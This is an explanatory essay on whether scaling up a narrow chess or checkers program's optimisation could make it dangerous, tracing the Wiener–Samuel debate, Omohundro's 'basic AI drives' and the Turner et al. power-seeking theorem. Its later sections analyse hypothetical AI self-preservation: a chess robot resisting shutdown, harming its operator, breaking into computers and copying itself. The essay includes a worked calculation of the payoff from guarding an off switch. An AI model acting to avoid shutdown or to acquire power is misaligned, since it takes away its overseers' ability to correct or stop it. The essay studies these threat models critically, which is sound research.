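# Could a narrow game-playing system become dangerous if its optimisation were scaled up?

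## What the question asks and how game-playing programs work

A claim that turns up in debates about AI safety is that even a chess program would become dangerous if enough optimisation went into it. Optimisation here means any process that selects for a high score, such as searching through moves, training a neural network or picking the best of many programs. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly the process selects. Chess programs serve as the example because they are extremely narrow. A narrow system handles one kind of task, and its inputs and outputs concern only that task. A general model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, learns from broad data and can attempt many unrelated tasks. It is unclear who believes the claim. In the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, a post on an online forum, one participant attributed it to the AI safety writer Eliezer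 Yudkowsky and many others. An employee of Yudkowsky's organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that they had never heard anyone express it.

"Dangerous" could mean several things here. A chess program might break into other computers to get more processing power, in which case its own optimisation would have caused harm outside the game. A person might misuse the program by cheating with it in a tournament or adapting its search method to plan an attack. The system might also malfunction, as when a robot arm that moves the pieces closes on somebody's finger.

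The main question is about harm caused by the system's own optimisation. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that this kind of harm deserves separate treatment because a capable system that pursued power as a means to its objective would work against the people trying to stop it. The damage from a plane crash or a nuclear meltdown is passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, but it does not actively resist the clean-up. Misuse and malfunction are real risks, but they can occur with weak programs too, so they are of little help in judging whether scaling up optimisation is itself the problem.

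### Games and minimax search

To a programmer, a game such as chess consists of a set of states, the legal moves in each state, a rule that determines the next state after each move, and a final result. A chess state records the arrangement of pieces, whose turn it is and who may still castle. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) represents the game as a tree, with positions as nodes and legal moves as the lines between them. The final value is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. This value is the objective, which the program's search or training raises.

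The older way of choosing a move is minimax. In the textbook *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces it to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing and explains that minimax programs share two parts, a search function that looks ahead and an evaluation function that scores each position.

A small game shows how game-playing programs work. Four matches lie on a table, two players take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose it is your turn.

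- If you take two, two remain, and your opponent can take both and win. The opponent could also blunder by taking only one, but minimax assumes the reply that is worst for you, so this move scores −1.
- If you take one, three remain. Whether your opponent then takes one or two, you can take whatever is left and win. This move scores +1.

Minimax works backwards from the end of the game, giving each position the highest available score when it is your turn and the lowest when it is your opponent's. Here the highest-scoring move is to take one match.

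Chess has too many possible lines of play to search to the end from the opening position, so a chess program stops after a certain number of turns and applies its evaluation function to the positions it has reached. It also saves work by using alpha-beta pruning. In the match game, suppose the program has already found that taking one wins. If it then considers taking two and finds a reply that defeats it, it can skip the other reply, because taking two can no longer be the better move. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, combines alpha-beta search with many rules of thumb for spending less time on unpromising lines. For years it evaluated positions with a weighted sum of human-designed features, such as material and king safety. Since version 12 it has also used a small neural network.

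### AlphaZero step by step

AlphaZero, which the AI company DeepMind presented in December 2017, replaces the hand-built parts with learning. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) or Go and no human games. It combines a neural network with a tree search.

The network takes in a position and gives out two things:

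$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

Here $s$ is the position and $\theta$ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The output $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is a number between −1 and +1 that estimates the final result for the player whose turn it is.

The search then runs a series of simulations from the current position. Each one starts at the top of the tree and follows moves downwards until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. At every position on the way, it picks the move $a$ with the highest value of

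$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The symbols mean the following:

- $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move.
- $P(s,a)$ is the probability that the network gave the move before any search.
- $N(s,a)$ is the number of times earlier simulations took the move, and $N(s)$ is the total for all moves from the position.
- $C(s)$ sets how much weight exploration gets.

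In the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, $C$ was a constant. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, give the AlphaZero version, in which it grows with the number of visits:

$$C(s) = \log\frac{1+N(s)+c_{base}}{c_{base}} + c_{init}$$

The growth is slow. With the value of 19,652 that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* uses for $c_{base}$, 800 visits add only about 0.04.

Suppose a position has two legal moves and 100 visits so far, and $C$ is 1.5. Move A has a network probability of 0.8, 90 visits and an average value of 0.10. Move B has a probability of 0.2, 10 visits and an average value of 0.05. A's total is 0.10 + 0.13 = 0.23, and B's is 0.05 + 0.27 = 0.32. The next simulation goes to B, even though A has the higher probability and average value, because B has had far fewer visits. As the visits increase, the second term shrinks and the average values determine the choice.

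When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search stores the new move probabilities, then carries the value $v$ back up the path, reversing its sign for the other player, and updates the averages and visit counts. If the game has ended there, the search uses the actual result instead of $v$. After the last simulation, a program in a match plays the move it visited most often from the current position. During training, it chooses a move at random in proportion to the visits, which gives it more varied games to learn from.

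If the network's first guess is poor, the search can miss a win. Maharaj and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open project that reproduces and extends AlphaZero, on a corrected version of Plaskett's Puzzle, an endgame study that several grandmasters failed to solve at a tournament in 1987. The network gave the winning first move a probability of 7.4% and a tempting knight capture 15.8%. The search then examined 60 million positions, 92.5% of them following the capture, and never found the forced checkmate.

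AlphaZero's training data come from self-play, which means games against itself. It starts with random weights, so the first games are close to nonsense. For each position in a finished game the training process keeps the final result $z$ and the search's visit proportions $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and it adjusts the weights to reduce this loss:

$$l = (z-v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

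The first term penalises bad predictions of the result. If the network estimated 0.4 and the player went on to win, the term is (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. The second term penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and those produced by the search. If every visit went to a move that the network had given a probability of 0.25, the term is −log 0.25, or about 1.39. The last term penalises large weights, and $c$ sets the strength of that penalty.

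The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so training the network to imitate the search improves the network. The improved network then makes the next search stronger. In chess, AlphaZero repeated this loop over 44 million games in about nine hours. The peer-reviewed 2018 paper *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports that AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 60 million.

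The loss depends only on what happens on the board. Once training stops, the weights are fixed, so winning or losing a match no longer changes the program.

### What the program receives and what it can output

For chess, the network's input is a stack of 119 grids, each 8 by 8. For each of the last eight positions, twelve grids mark where each player's pieces of each type stand, and two record repetitions of the position, which makes 112 grids. The other seven hold the colour of the player to move, the move count, the castling rights and the number of moves without progress. The search also has a limit on how much it can search and the rules of chess, which it uses to work out the position after each move. The input contains no information about who the opponent is or what computer the program is running on.

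The network's move output has 4,672 entries, and the arithmetic is easy to check. A move starts from one of 64 squares, and for each square there are 73 ways to move:

- 56 are queen-style moves, of one to seven squares in eight directions. These also cover rooks, bishops, kings and most pawn moves.
- 8 are knight moves.
- 9 are pawn promotions to a knight, bishop or rook. Promotion to a queen counts as an ordinary pawn move.

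AlphaZero represents chess moves with 4,672 codes, one for each combination of 64 starting squares and 73 types of move. Many of these codes are impossible in any position because they would take a piece off the board, such as a move seven squares outward from a corner. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* describes a shorter list of 1,862 moves for the same game. Before AlphaZero plays, it sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. Its only external output is one legal move, or a resignation when the position looks hopeless.

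A system's action space is the set of all outputs it can give, and AlphaZero's is tiny. Choosing one of its 4,672 codes conveys about 12 bits of information, less than two letters of ordinary computer text.

A program with a small action space can still plan. Carlsmith counts AlphaZero as an agentic planner, meaning a system that uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans towards an objective. He says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, lacks what he calls strategic awareness, because its models are "limited to the Go board". A strategically aware system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from switching it off. AlphaZero searches with a world model, a representation of how its surroundings respond to its actions, that covers only the rules of chess. By Carlsmith's test, it therefore lacks strategic awareness too.

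### Measuring strength and compute

Elo ratings measure how strong a player is relative to other players. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the predicted chance that A wins, leaving draws aside, is

$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Equal ratings give 50%, a lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and a lead of 400 gives about 91%. (The AlphaZero and AlphaGo Zero papers print this formula with *e* in place of 10. That must be a slip or a different convention for the constant, because with *e* a 200-point lead would give only 62%, and the AlphaGo Zero paper puts it at 75%.) The scale has no upper limit. A rating of 5,000 indicates which programs a player would beat at this particular game, but not how capable it is at anything else.

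Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. Researchers usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. They commonly estimate the total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed in FLOP per second, the training time and the fraction of the chips' capacity that was in use. Silver and colleagues report the hardware and the hours for AlphaZero's chess training but no FLOP figure. They generated the games on 5,000 of Google's first-generation AI chips over nine hours, or about 45,000 chip-hours. Converting that into FLOP means guessing how much of the chips' capacity was in use.

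### What "more optimisation" can mean

People who talk about scaling up a chess program's optimisation may mean quite different procedures, and the answer may differ for each.

The simplest way to scale up a game-playing program is to give it more search per move. The weights stay fixed, and the program examines more positions before it plays. This can make it much stronger. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues tested AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's direct predecessor, with and without search. The network alone, playing the move it rated most likely, had a rating of 3,055. With five seconds of search per move, the rating was 5,185. Taken literally, that gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. Extra search can also reverse a program's evaluation of a position. Maharaj and colleagues gave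 Stockfish the original version of Plaskett's Puzzle. After 77 seconds, it rated White as losing and did not have the winning move in its top five. After 18 minutes, it had found the move and put White's chance of winning at about 91%. In both programs, though, all the extra calculation went into choosing a move in the game.

More training of the same network changes its weights but not the format of its inputs and outputs, and the loss still depends only on games. But the loss rewards good predictions without specifying how the network should make them, so knowing the training objective is not enough to know what the trained network computes. Arguments that heavy training might produce something unexpected inside a narrow system start from this fact.

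Developers can also select among whole running programs by their measured results. AlphaGo Zero's training included a mild form of this. Each new version of the network played 400 games against the best version so far, and replaced it if it won more than 55% of them. Those versions differed only in their weights. If the candidates also differed in their code, and developers ran them on a shared machine and kept whichever won most often, a program that won by slowing down its opponent's process would pass the test as well as one that played better. This kind of selection acts on everything that affects the measured result, including things that the rules of the game leave out.

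An unrestricted search over all possible programs is a thought experiment in which a procedure tries every program up to some great length and returns the one that wins the most chess games. Nobody could run it, since there are more than $10^{300}$ different strings of just 1,000 bits, which is very short for a program. The winner might not resemble a chess program. It could contain a detailed model of the computer it runs on, or of the people watching, if that helped it win. An argument that a certain kind of program exists among all possible programs applies to AlphaZero only if AlphaZero's training could produce one, and much of the disagreement is about whether it could.

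Finally, a developer could take a general language model and train it very hard to win at chess. The game would be the same, and the reward could be too, but a language model starts with a great deal of information about computers, people and institutions, and its output is text. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces can write $10^{50}$ different ten-piece replies. If its developers also let it run commands on a computer, some of those replies will do things that no chess move can.

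## 1960: Wiener and Samuel disagree about a checkers program

In 1960 Norbert Wiener and Arthur Samuel argued in the journal *Science* about whether learning machines could get out of their makers' control. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the author of *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in machines and living things. Samuel worked at IBM, where he had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts) better than he could. Wiener took the program as a warning, but Samuel thought Wiener was badly wrong.

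### How the program learned

Samuel described the program in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959). He estimated that a full search of the game would involve about $10^{40}$ choices of moves. At three choices per billionth of a second, that would take $10^{21}$ centuries. The program therefore used minimax with a short look-ahead. It usually looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, and went as far as 20 when captures were pending. It then scored the positions it had reached with a weighted sum:

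$$\text{score} = A + w_1f_1 + w_2f_2 + \dots + w_{16}f_{16}$$

Here $A$ is the advantage in pieces, with a king worth one and a half ordinary pieces. Each $f$ compares the two sides on one feature of the board, and each $w$ is the weight of that feature. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the program used 16 at a time. It had to learn how much each one mattered and whether having it was good or bad.

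Changing the weights can change which move the program plays. Suppose two moves leave the pieces level. One gives a lead of 2 on the first feature, and the other a lead of 1 on the second. With weights of 4 and 16, the moves score 8 and 16, so the program plays the second move. If learning changes the weights to 16 and 4, the scores become 32 and 4, and it plays the first.

The program learned by comparing its score for a position with the score it got one turn later by looking ahead. If the later score was higher, the earlier one had probably been too low, so the features that had raised it should have had more weight. If the later score was lower, the features that had reduced the earlier one should have had more weight. The program kept a running record of how well each feature agreed with these corrections. It gave the largest weight to the feature with the strongest record and scaled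 the others down in powers of two. When a feature had ranked last eight times, the program moved it to the back of the reserve list and replaced it with another. AlphaZero's training uses the same basic idea, since the network learns from the results of its own search.

For self-play, Samuel had the program act as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha adjusted its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta copied Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost three times, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero, in case the learning had got stuck on a mediocre set of weights that no small change could improve.

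In a footnote, Samuel described a loophole in this method. The program adjusted its weights to make earlier scores agree with later ones. A score that counted the squares on the board would agree perfectly, because the number never changes, but it would be useless for choosing moves. Samuel closed the loophole by including the piece advantage in every score as a term the program could not alter. The sign of that term also set the program's goal. If it were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to lose pieces, and more learning would make it better at losing them.

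In the first 28 test games, Alpha won 16 and lost 12, but its progress was erratic. It won six of the seven games from 8 to 14 and only two of the last seven. Samuel then made several changes, such as requiring Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta took over its weights. In the next 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. The two results are not strictly comparable, partly because a programming error stopped Beta from taking over Alpha's weights during part of the second series.

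Samuel also tried a version that learned by memorising positions and their scores. It eventually stored about 53,000 positions. When a three-move search reached a stored position whose score came from an earlier three-move search, the program was in effect searching six moves ahead. This version played good openings but overall still played only at the level of a better-than-average novice.

The paper's best-known claim is that the program could learn to play better than its author in 8 or 10 hours of machine play. Samuel was not a checkers expert, so this was a modest standard. *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, a University of Alberta page by the team behind the later checkers program Chinook, calls Samuel's program a monumental achievement for its day but says it "never lived up to the billing".

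### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, argued against the common view that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, and that they can therefore always control it. He pointed to checkers programs that beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play (his figure is higher than Samuel's). Although the designer had fixed the list of features, the programs found tactics and weightings he had not foreseen.

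Samuel's results support this. In the second series of tests, the program found after 13 or 14 games that many features had started with the wrong sign, and it worked out the right signs, which Samuel had not known.

Wiener went further and said that such programs "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This overstates the case, because although Samuel lost games to his program, he could restore an earlier set of weights by hand or change the limits on its look-ahead whenever he liked.

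Wiener next allowed that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but he warned that their understanding could come long after the machine had finished. A driver who reacts too slowly will hit the wall before braking. The checkers program is a poor example of this danger, since it took about 30 seconds per move and a bad move could do no more than lose a game.

He then argued that an off switch is not enough, because people also have to know when to use it. He compared them to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he can no longer sense his body's position. His industrial example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time the owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, the unsold bottles have bankrupted him. This can happen even if the factory has no intelligence, as long as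 it keeps producing worthless bottles and the owner lacks the information to intervene.

Wiener returned to the problem in *God and Golem, Inc.*, whose preface is dated August 1963. He argued that people usually get what they want by comparing their progress with their expectations and turning back if something looks wrong. If they hand this process to a machine they cannot inspect until it has finished, the chance of catastrophe rises. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first trial of an automatically steered car unless it had a handle for taking over.

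The most serious example in the 1960 article is a machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it with a war game, because fighting enough real nuclear wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. Wiener thought that if the game's rules for winning did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points and sacrificed everything else, including national survival.

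Suppose, for example, that the war game awards ten points for each enemy missile site destroyed and nothing for saving one's own cities. A program that examines only a few plans finds one that destroys three sites and provokes little retaliation, for 30 points. A stronger program examines many more plans and finds one that destroys five sites but loses every city on its own side, for 50 points. Its makers would consider this a far worse result, despite the higher score.

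More optimisation can make things worse when the score is a poor measure of the real aim. Checkers does not have this problem, because the rules determine who has won and winning is all that anyone wants from the program. Wiener accepted this in *God and Golem*, where he wrote that the standard of success "creates no problem" for game-playing machines. The difficulty comes with tasks such as translation, where people must judge whether the machine has succeeded and cannot easily turn their judgement into rules.

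The war machine is also dangerous because somebody has connected it to weapons. Wiener's concern applies to present-day systems trained in simulated combat, but making a checkers program stronger does not change what its score measures or give it control of a missile. The 1960 article therefore does not support the claim that a game-playing program would become dangerous through skill alone.

One part of the article does suggest that capability itself is the threat. Wiener compared machines to slaves. An owner wants a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, he wrote, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He expected that as machines improved, the dominance that the Victorian writer Samuel Butler had predicted for them would come "nearer and nearer". This is the weakest part of his case. An enslaved Greek philosopher's intelligence was a problem for his Roman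 master because the philosopher had wishes of his own. The checkers program had no such wishes, and getting better at checkers did not give it any.

### Samuel's reply

Samuel's reply appeared in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the passage quoted by Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he says that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He adds that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people have not put in. In his view, any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" derived from them by rules the programmer specified. He says anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

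This is a good answer to the comparison with slaves. The checkers program manoeuvred to get a king because kings raised its score, under a rule Samuel had written. It could learn only about features of the board. It gave its moves through console lights and a printer, and received its opponent's through switches or punched cards. Longer training could have improved its weights, but could not have given it a new way to affect the world.

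Samuel's reply does not resolve the problem in the war game, though. The programmer tells the machine to score points, and its search finds that the best way to score them involves losing every city. That plan follows from the programmer's instruction by the programmer's rules, which makes it what Samuel calls a subsidiary intention. The result can therefore be a disaster even if the machine has no will of its own.

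Samuel's argument also conflates the claim that everything a program does follows from its instructions and inputs with the claim that the programmer can tell in advance what it will do. The first does not imply the second. The rules of checkers determine whether perfect play wins or draws, but Samuel, who knew all the rules, estimated that working through the possibilities would take $10^{21}$ centuries.

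Wiener made a similar point in *God and Golem*. He accepted that the designer had, in one sense, built all of the program's unexpected intelligence into it. But he argued that if Samuel had foreseen all its new habits, he should have had no trouble beating it. Instead, Samuel lost to it fairly consistently for a considerable period, though he could win again after some instruction and practice. The argument is not quite conclusive, because a player can understand an opponent's general approach and still lose to faster calculation.

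Burck (1964), in the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, reports that Samuel's checkers program by then consistently beat him. Samuel himself put its success down to memory, accuracy and speed, which let it carry out in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. But as Wiener argued, a programmer who needs years to work out a move cannot foresee it in time to prevent it.

### Samuel's later comments

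Samuel (1962) held to his view in *Artificial Intelligence*, calling the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He told Burck that programs would one day modify their own rules, write programs for other machines and even design more powerful machines. But he said people would first have to show the programs how, which would require people to understand more, so people would stay on top.

Samuel's checkers program is evidence against that last step. He understood the procedure for adjusting the weights, because he had written it, but he did not know which weights it would produce. Someone could likewise understand a method for designing better machines without being able to predict what those machines would be like.

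Samuel allowed one possible exception, a machine as complex as the human brain that might act independently of people. He thought building a reasonable copy of the brain was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. His 1959 paper had distinguished two approaches to machine learning. Randomly connected networks, trained by reward and punishment, might lead to general-purpose learning machines, but he thought such machines were a long way off. His own approach was to design a program to learn one specific thing, which required reprogramming for each new use. AlphaZero has features of both approaches. It learns with a neural network, but its inputs and outputs are as narrow as those of Samuel's program.

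In March 1981, Samuel drafted comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers for the mathematician P. R. Masani. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, called that paper level-headed but wrote that Wiener had later developed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He added that events had shown Wiener's fears to be largely unjustified. In another draft that week, Samuel (1981) accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

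Wiener probably did not start out calm and become fearful later. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* describes an article he drafted for the *New York Times* in 1949, in which he warned that machines would do what people asked and not what they ought to ask. Samuel also approved of a line from the earlier paper, where Wiener said the danger lay in "our own stupidities and shortcomings". That is a fair description of the war game, in which people choose the wrong score and then trust a machine to pursue it. Wiener still blamed people in his interview for U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*. Asked whether computers might get the upper hand, he said they might and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness".

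## 2008 onwards: the argument that a chess robot would resist being switched off

Samuel told Wiener that a machine has no will of its own. Half a century later, the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system with a harmless goal could still do harm. His argument does not require the machine to have a will. His opening example was a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers took special precautions, he wrote, the robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources "without regard for anyone else's safety". People who say that even a chess program could become dangerous may well have this paper in mind.

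### Omohundro's argument

Omohundro presented the paper in Memphis in March 2008. The roboticist Ron Arkin had just ended a talk on military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In the published transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replies that even chess robots could be harmful. He defines an intelligent system as one that pursues a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to achieve it. He says that almost every "sufficiently powerful" system would end up with the same tendencies, whether engineers built it from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else.

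Omohundro (2013) spells out the steps in a later version of the argument, *Rational agents have universal drives*. He imagines a robot whose utility function rewards winning as many chess games as possible against good players. A utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and a rational agent, in the economist's sense, picks the action with the highest expected number. An unplugged robot wins no more games, so being unplugged scores very low. Preventing this becomes an instrumental subgoal, one worth pursuing because it helps achieve the final goal. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug the robot, its best plan may be to kill the roboticist, since the utility function does not penalise murder.

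The same reasoning leads to other subgoals. The robot would play better with more computing power and with money for chess books and tutors, so it would have a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also have a reason to copy itself, so that the copies could keep playing if someone destroyed the original. It would look for a better search algorithm, because the effort of finding one is made once and the benefit lasts for every later game. It would resist anyone who tried to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro calls these subgoals "drives", tendencies that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts them. He thought designers could counter them by adding cooperative goals, and that society would need laws for machines as it has for people.

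Omohundro also expected powerful systems to maximise expected utility. According to a theorem in economics, an agent that does not behave as if it were maximising some utility function is open to exploitation. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person could drive in circles forever, wasting time and energy without becoming better off. He expected a self-improving system to find such flaws in itself and remove them.

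This does not show that a chess program would become the robot he describes. The theorem does not restrict what the utility function covers. A program that maximises the expected result of the current game is already consistent, so removing inconsistencies would not extend its objective to later games.

Omohundro's talk includes an example of how the wording of the goal could change the robot's behaviour. The robot would keep a count of its wins in memory. If its goal were to make that number as large as possible, it could add to the number without playing chess. His remedy is to define the goal by what happens in the world. That would stop the cheating, but a goal about events in the world can also give the robot a reason to avoid being switched off.

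### How much the robot gains by staying on

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose the robot plays $g$ games a day, and at the end of each day there is a chance $p$ that somebody switches it off for good. The expected number of games is

$$g + g(1-p) + g(1-p)^2 + \dots = \frac{g}{p}$$

At 100 games a day and a 1% daily chance of shutdown, the robot would play 10,000 games on average. If guarding its switch reduced the chance to 0.1%, it would average 100,000. If guarding also took half its time, leaving 50 games a day, it would still average 50,000, five times as many as without guarding. If it wins a fixed share of its games, its average number of wins grows in the same proportion.

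There is no obvious point at which the robot should stop taking precautions. If more extreme measures cut the daily chance to 0.01% but left time for only ten games a day, its expected total would be 100,000 games, twice as many as with the milder ones. Copying itself would also help, because a second robot that plays at the same rate and runs the same risk would add another 10,000 games to the original total.

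The result depends heavily on how far ahead the objective looks. This table gives the expected number of games if only those within a certain period count:

| Period that counts | No guarding: 100 games a day, 1% risk | Guarding: 50 games a day, 0.1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 960 | 500 |
| 100 days | 6,340 | 4,760 |
| 1 year | 9,740 | 15,300 |
| No limit | 10,000 | 50,000 |

With these numbers, guarding the switch pays only if the objective covers more than about six months.

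A learner scored on a single game gains nothing from surviving until tomorrow or from having a copy. It could benefit only from preventing a shutdown during the game, and only if that shutdown counted as a loss. If the risk of shutdown is 1% a day and it plays 100 games a day, the risk is about 0.01% per game, so even complete protection would add almost nothing to its score. Using half its thinking time on the off switch would probably lower its score by more than the protection would add.

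### What a chess engine lacks

The calculation depends on several things that a chess robot might have and that an ordinary chess engine does not.

- The robot's objective covers events in the world over time, since it counts every game the robot will ever win. AlphaZero's training and Stockfish's search deal with one game at a time, and neither keeps a running total that a shutdown would cut short.
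- The robot's world model includes the robot itself and its switch. A chess engine's model stops at the board, so it cannot predict that a hand moving towards a power cable will end its play.
- The robot has actions that can affect the switch. A chess engine can only choose a legal move or resign.
- The robot plans over months. A chess engine may look dozens of moves ahead, but every line it examines stops at the end of the game, if not before.

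If a chess engine with a mechanical arm still chooses only among chess moves, and separate software turns each choice into a movement, the engine has no way to plan an attack on the switch, even if the arm can reach it. The arm could still hit the switch, or a person, by accident.

More computing power makes chess engines play better, so in one sense they would benefit from acquiring it. But this does not affect an engine's choices if its model contains no computers and none of its moves can obtain one. Searching more on each move does not change either of these conditions. It is a separate question whether long training could produce a planner with wider aims inside the network, and researchers examined it in detail in 2019.

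Carlsmith avoids this gap by limiting his argument to planners with strategic awareness, whose models fairly accurately represent the effects of gaining and keeping power. These planners must also outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion, whereas being the best at chess brings little power. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from such systems, rather than from chess programs, at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%.

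### Broersen's objection and Omohundro's answer

Jan Broersen made a similar objection in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project funded by the European Research Council. He wrote that he had looked online for others with the same criticism and found none.

Broersen first denies that present AI systems have goals. People define the space of possibilities and the procedure for searching it, so the goal of winning belongs to them. He accepts that it can be useful to talk as if a program had goals, so his main argument is that such a goal has meaning only within the search space people defined for it. A chess program with enormous computing power would still be searching the game of chess. He says it "makes no sense" to suggest that the program would start looking for ways to win outside the game, which he considers impossible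 by definition.

He agrees that a program whose search space included actions outside chess could find the tactics Omohundro describes, but says that assuming such a search space begs the question. He gives the example of a military drone that can already identify and kill combatants, and says that people who taught it chess should not be surprised if it killed its opponent.

Broersen is right about ordinary chess engines, but "by definition" is too strong. People define what the algorithm searches over, but a running program also uses memory and processor time, which the definition of chess does not cover.

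Broersen's concession about wider search spaces also applies to more systems than he suggests. An AI agent that can write and run commands on a computer has a search space that may include the off switch, even if its developers never gave it a gun or any other obviously dangerous ability. His objection to Omohundro's conclusion therefore holds for a chess engine, but not for every system that somebody asks to play chess.

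Omohundro (2016) answers sceptics in a short blog post, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. He argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and you play no chess when you are turned off, you should try to stay on. He says his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble understanding this, while adults in his audiences stood up red-faced and shouted that economics does not describe intelligence. Others told him that he was treating machines like people, or that his argument applied only to evolved systems. He replies that the logic applies to anything trying to accomplish something, including companies, insect hives and bacteria. He allows exceptions for "perverse" goals, such as turning yourself off.

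The claim that a chess robot would resist being switched off is hard to dispute if the robot's goal covers future games. A shutdown tomorrow is irrelevant to a robot that only aims to play its current game well. The robot described in 2013 has the stronger goal of winning as many games as possible, which the argument requires.

The word "should" also describes only what would serve the goal, and a system may have no way to discover this or act on it. A bacterium, for example, has no defence against a laboratory worker who decides to throw away the dish, even though this is very bad for its reproduction. Omohundro's answer therefore addresses the view that only living things could have a reason to stay on, but not Broersen's point that a chess program searches only the game.

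### What the power-seeking theorem proves

Omohundro argued from an example. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, conference version 2021), Turner, Smith and colleagues tried to prove something more general about what the best behaviour usually looks like when we know an agent's environment but not its goal.

The setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each state, and the probabilities of moving to each next state. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible.

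In a small example, an agent can either switch itself off permanently or stay on and settle permanently in one of three rooms, and only its long-run average reward counts. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Switching off is optimal only in the 6 where it has the reward of 4, and staying on is optimal in the other 18.

The proof starts with any reward function that makes switching off the best choice. Swapping the reward for being off with the reward for one of the rooms makes staying on the best choice instead. Every reward function that favours shutdown therefore has at least one partner that favours staying on, and additional rooms provide more partners. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most of the versions produced by rearranging the rewards this way, with each version counted equally.

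They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

Here $R(s)$ is the reward for the current state $s$, and $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the most reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot change its current state. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over possible reward functions. If each state has a random reward between 0 and 1, the state of being permanently off has a power of 1/2, the average of one random draw. A state from which the agent can choose between two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, because the larger of two draws averages 2/3.

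Turner and colleagues apply the result to the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. In their example, going left means immediate death, while the other directions leave thousands of outcomes available. Most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, even though most of them differ greatly from the game's real scoring system. If a task's model includes shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, most reward functions likewise favour avoiding it.

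The theorem covers only optimal policies in environments with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe. Trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their surroundings. In some environments, the optimal policy for most reward functions does not involve gaining power. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that give weight to the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they do not yet formally understand when a power-seeking agent would disempower anyone else.

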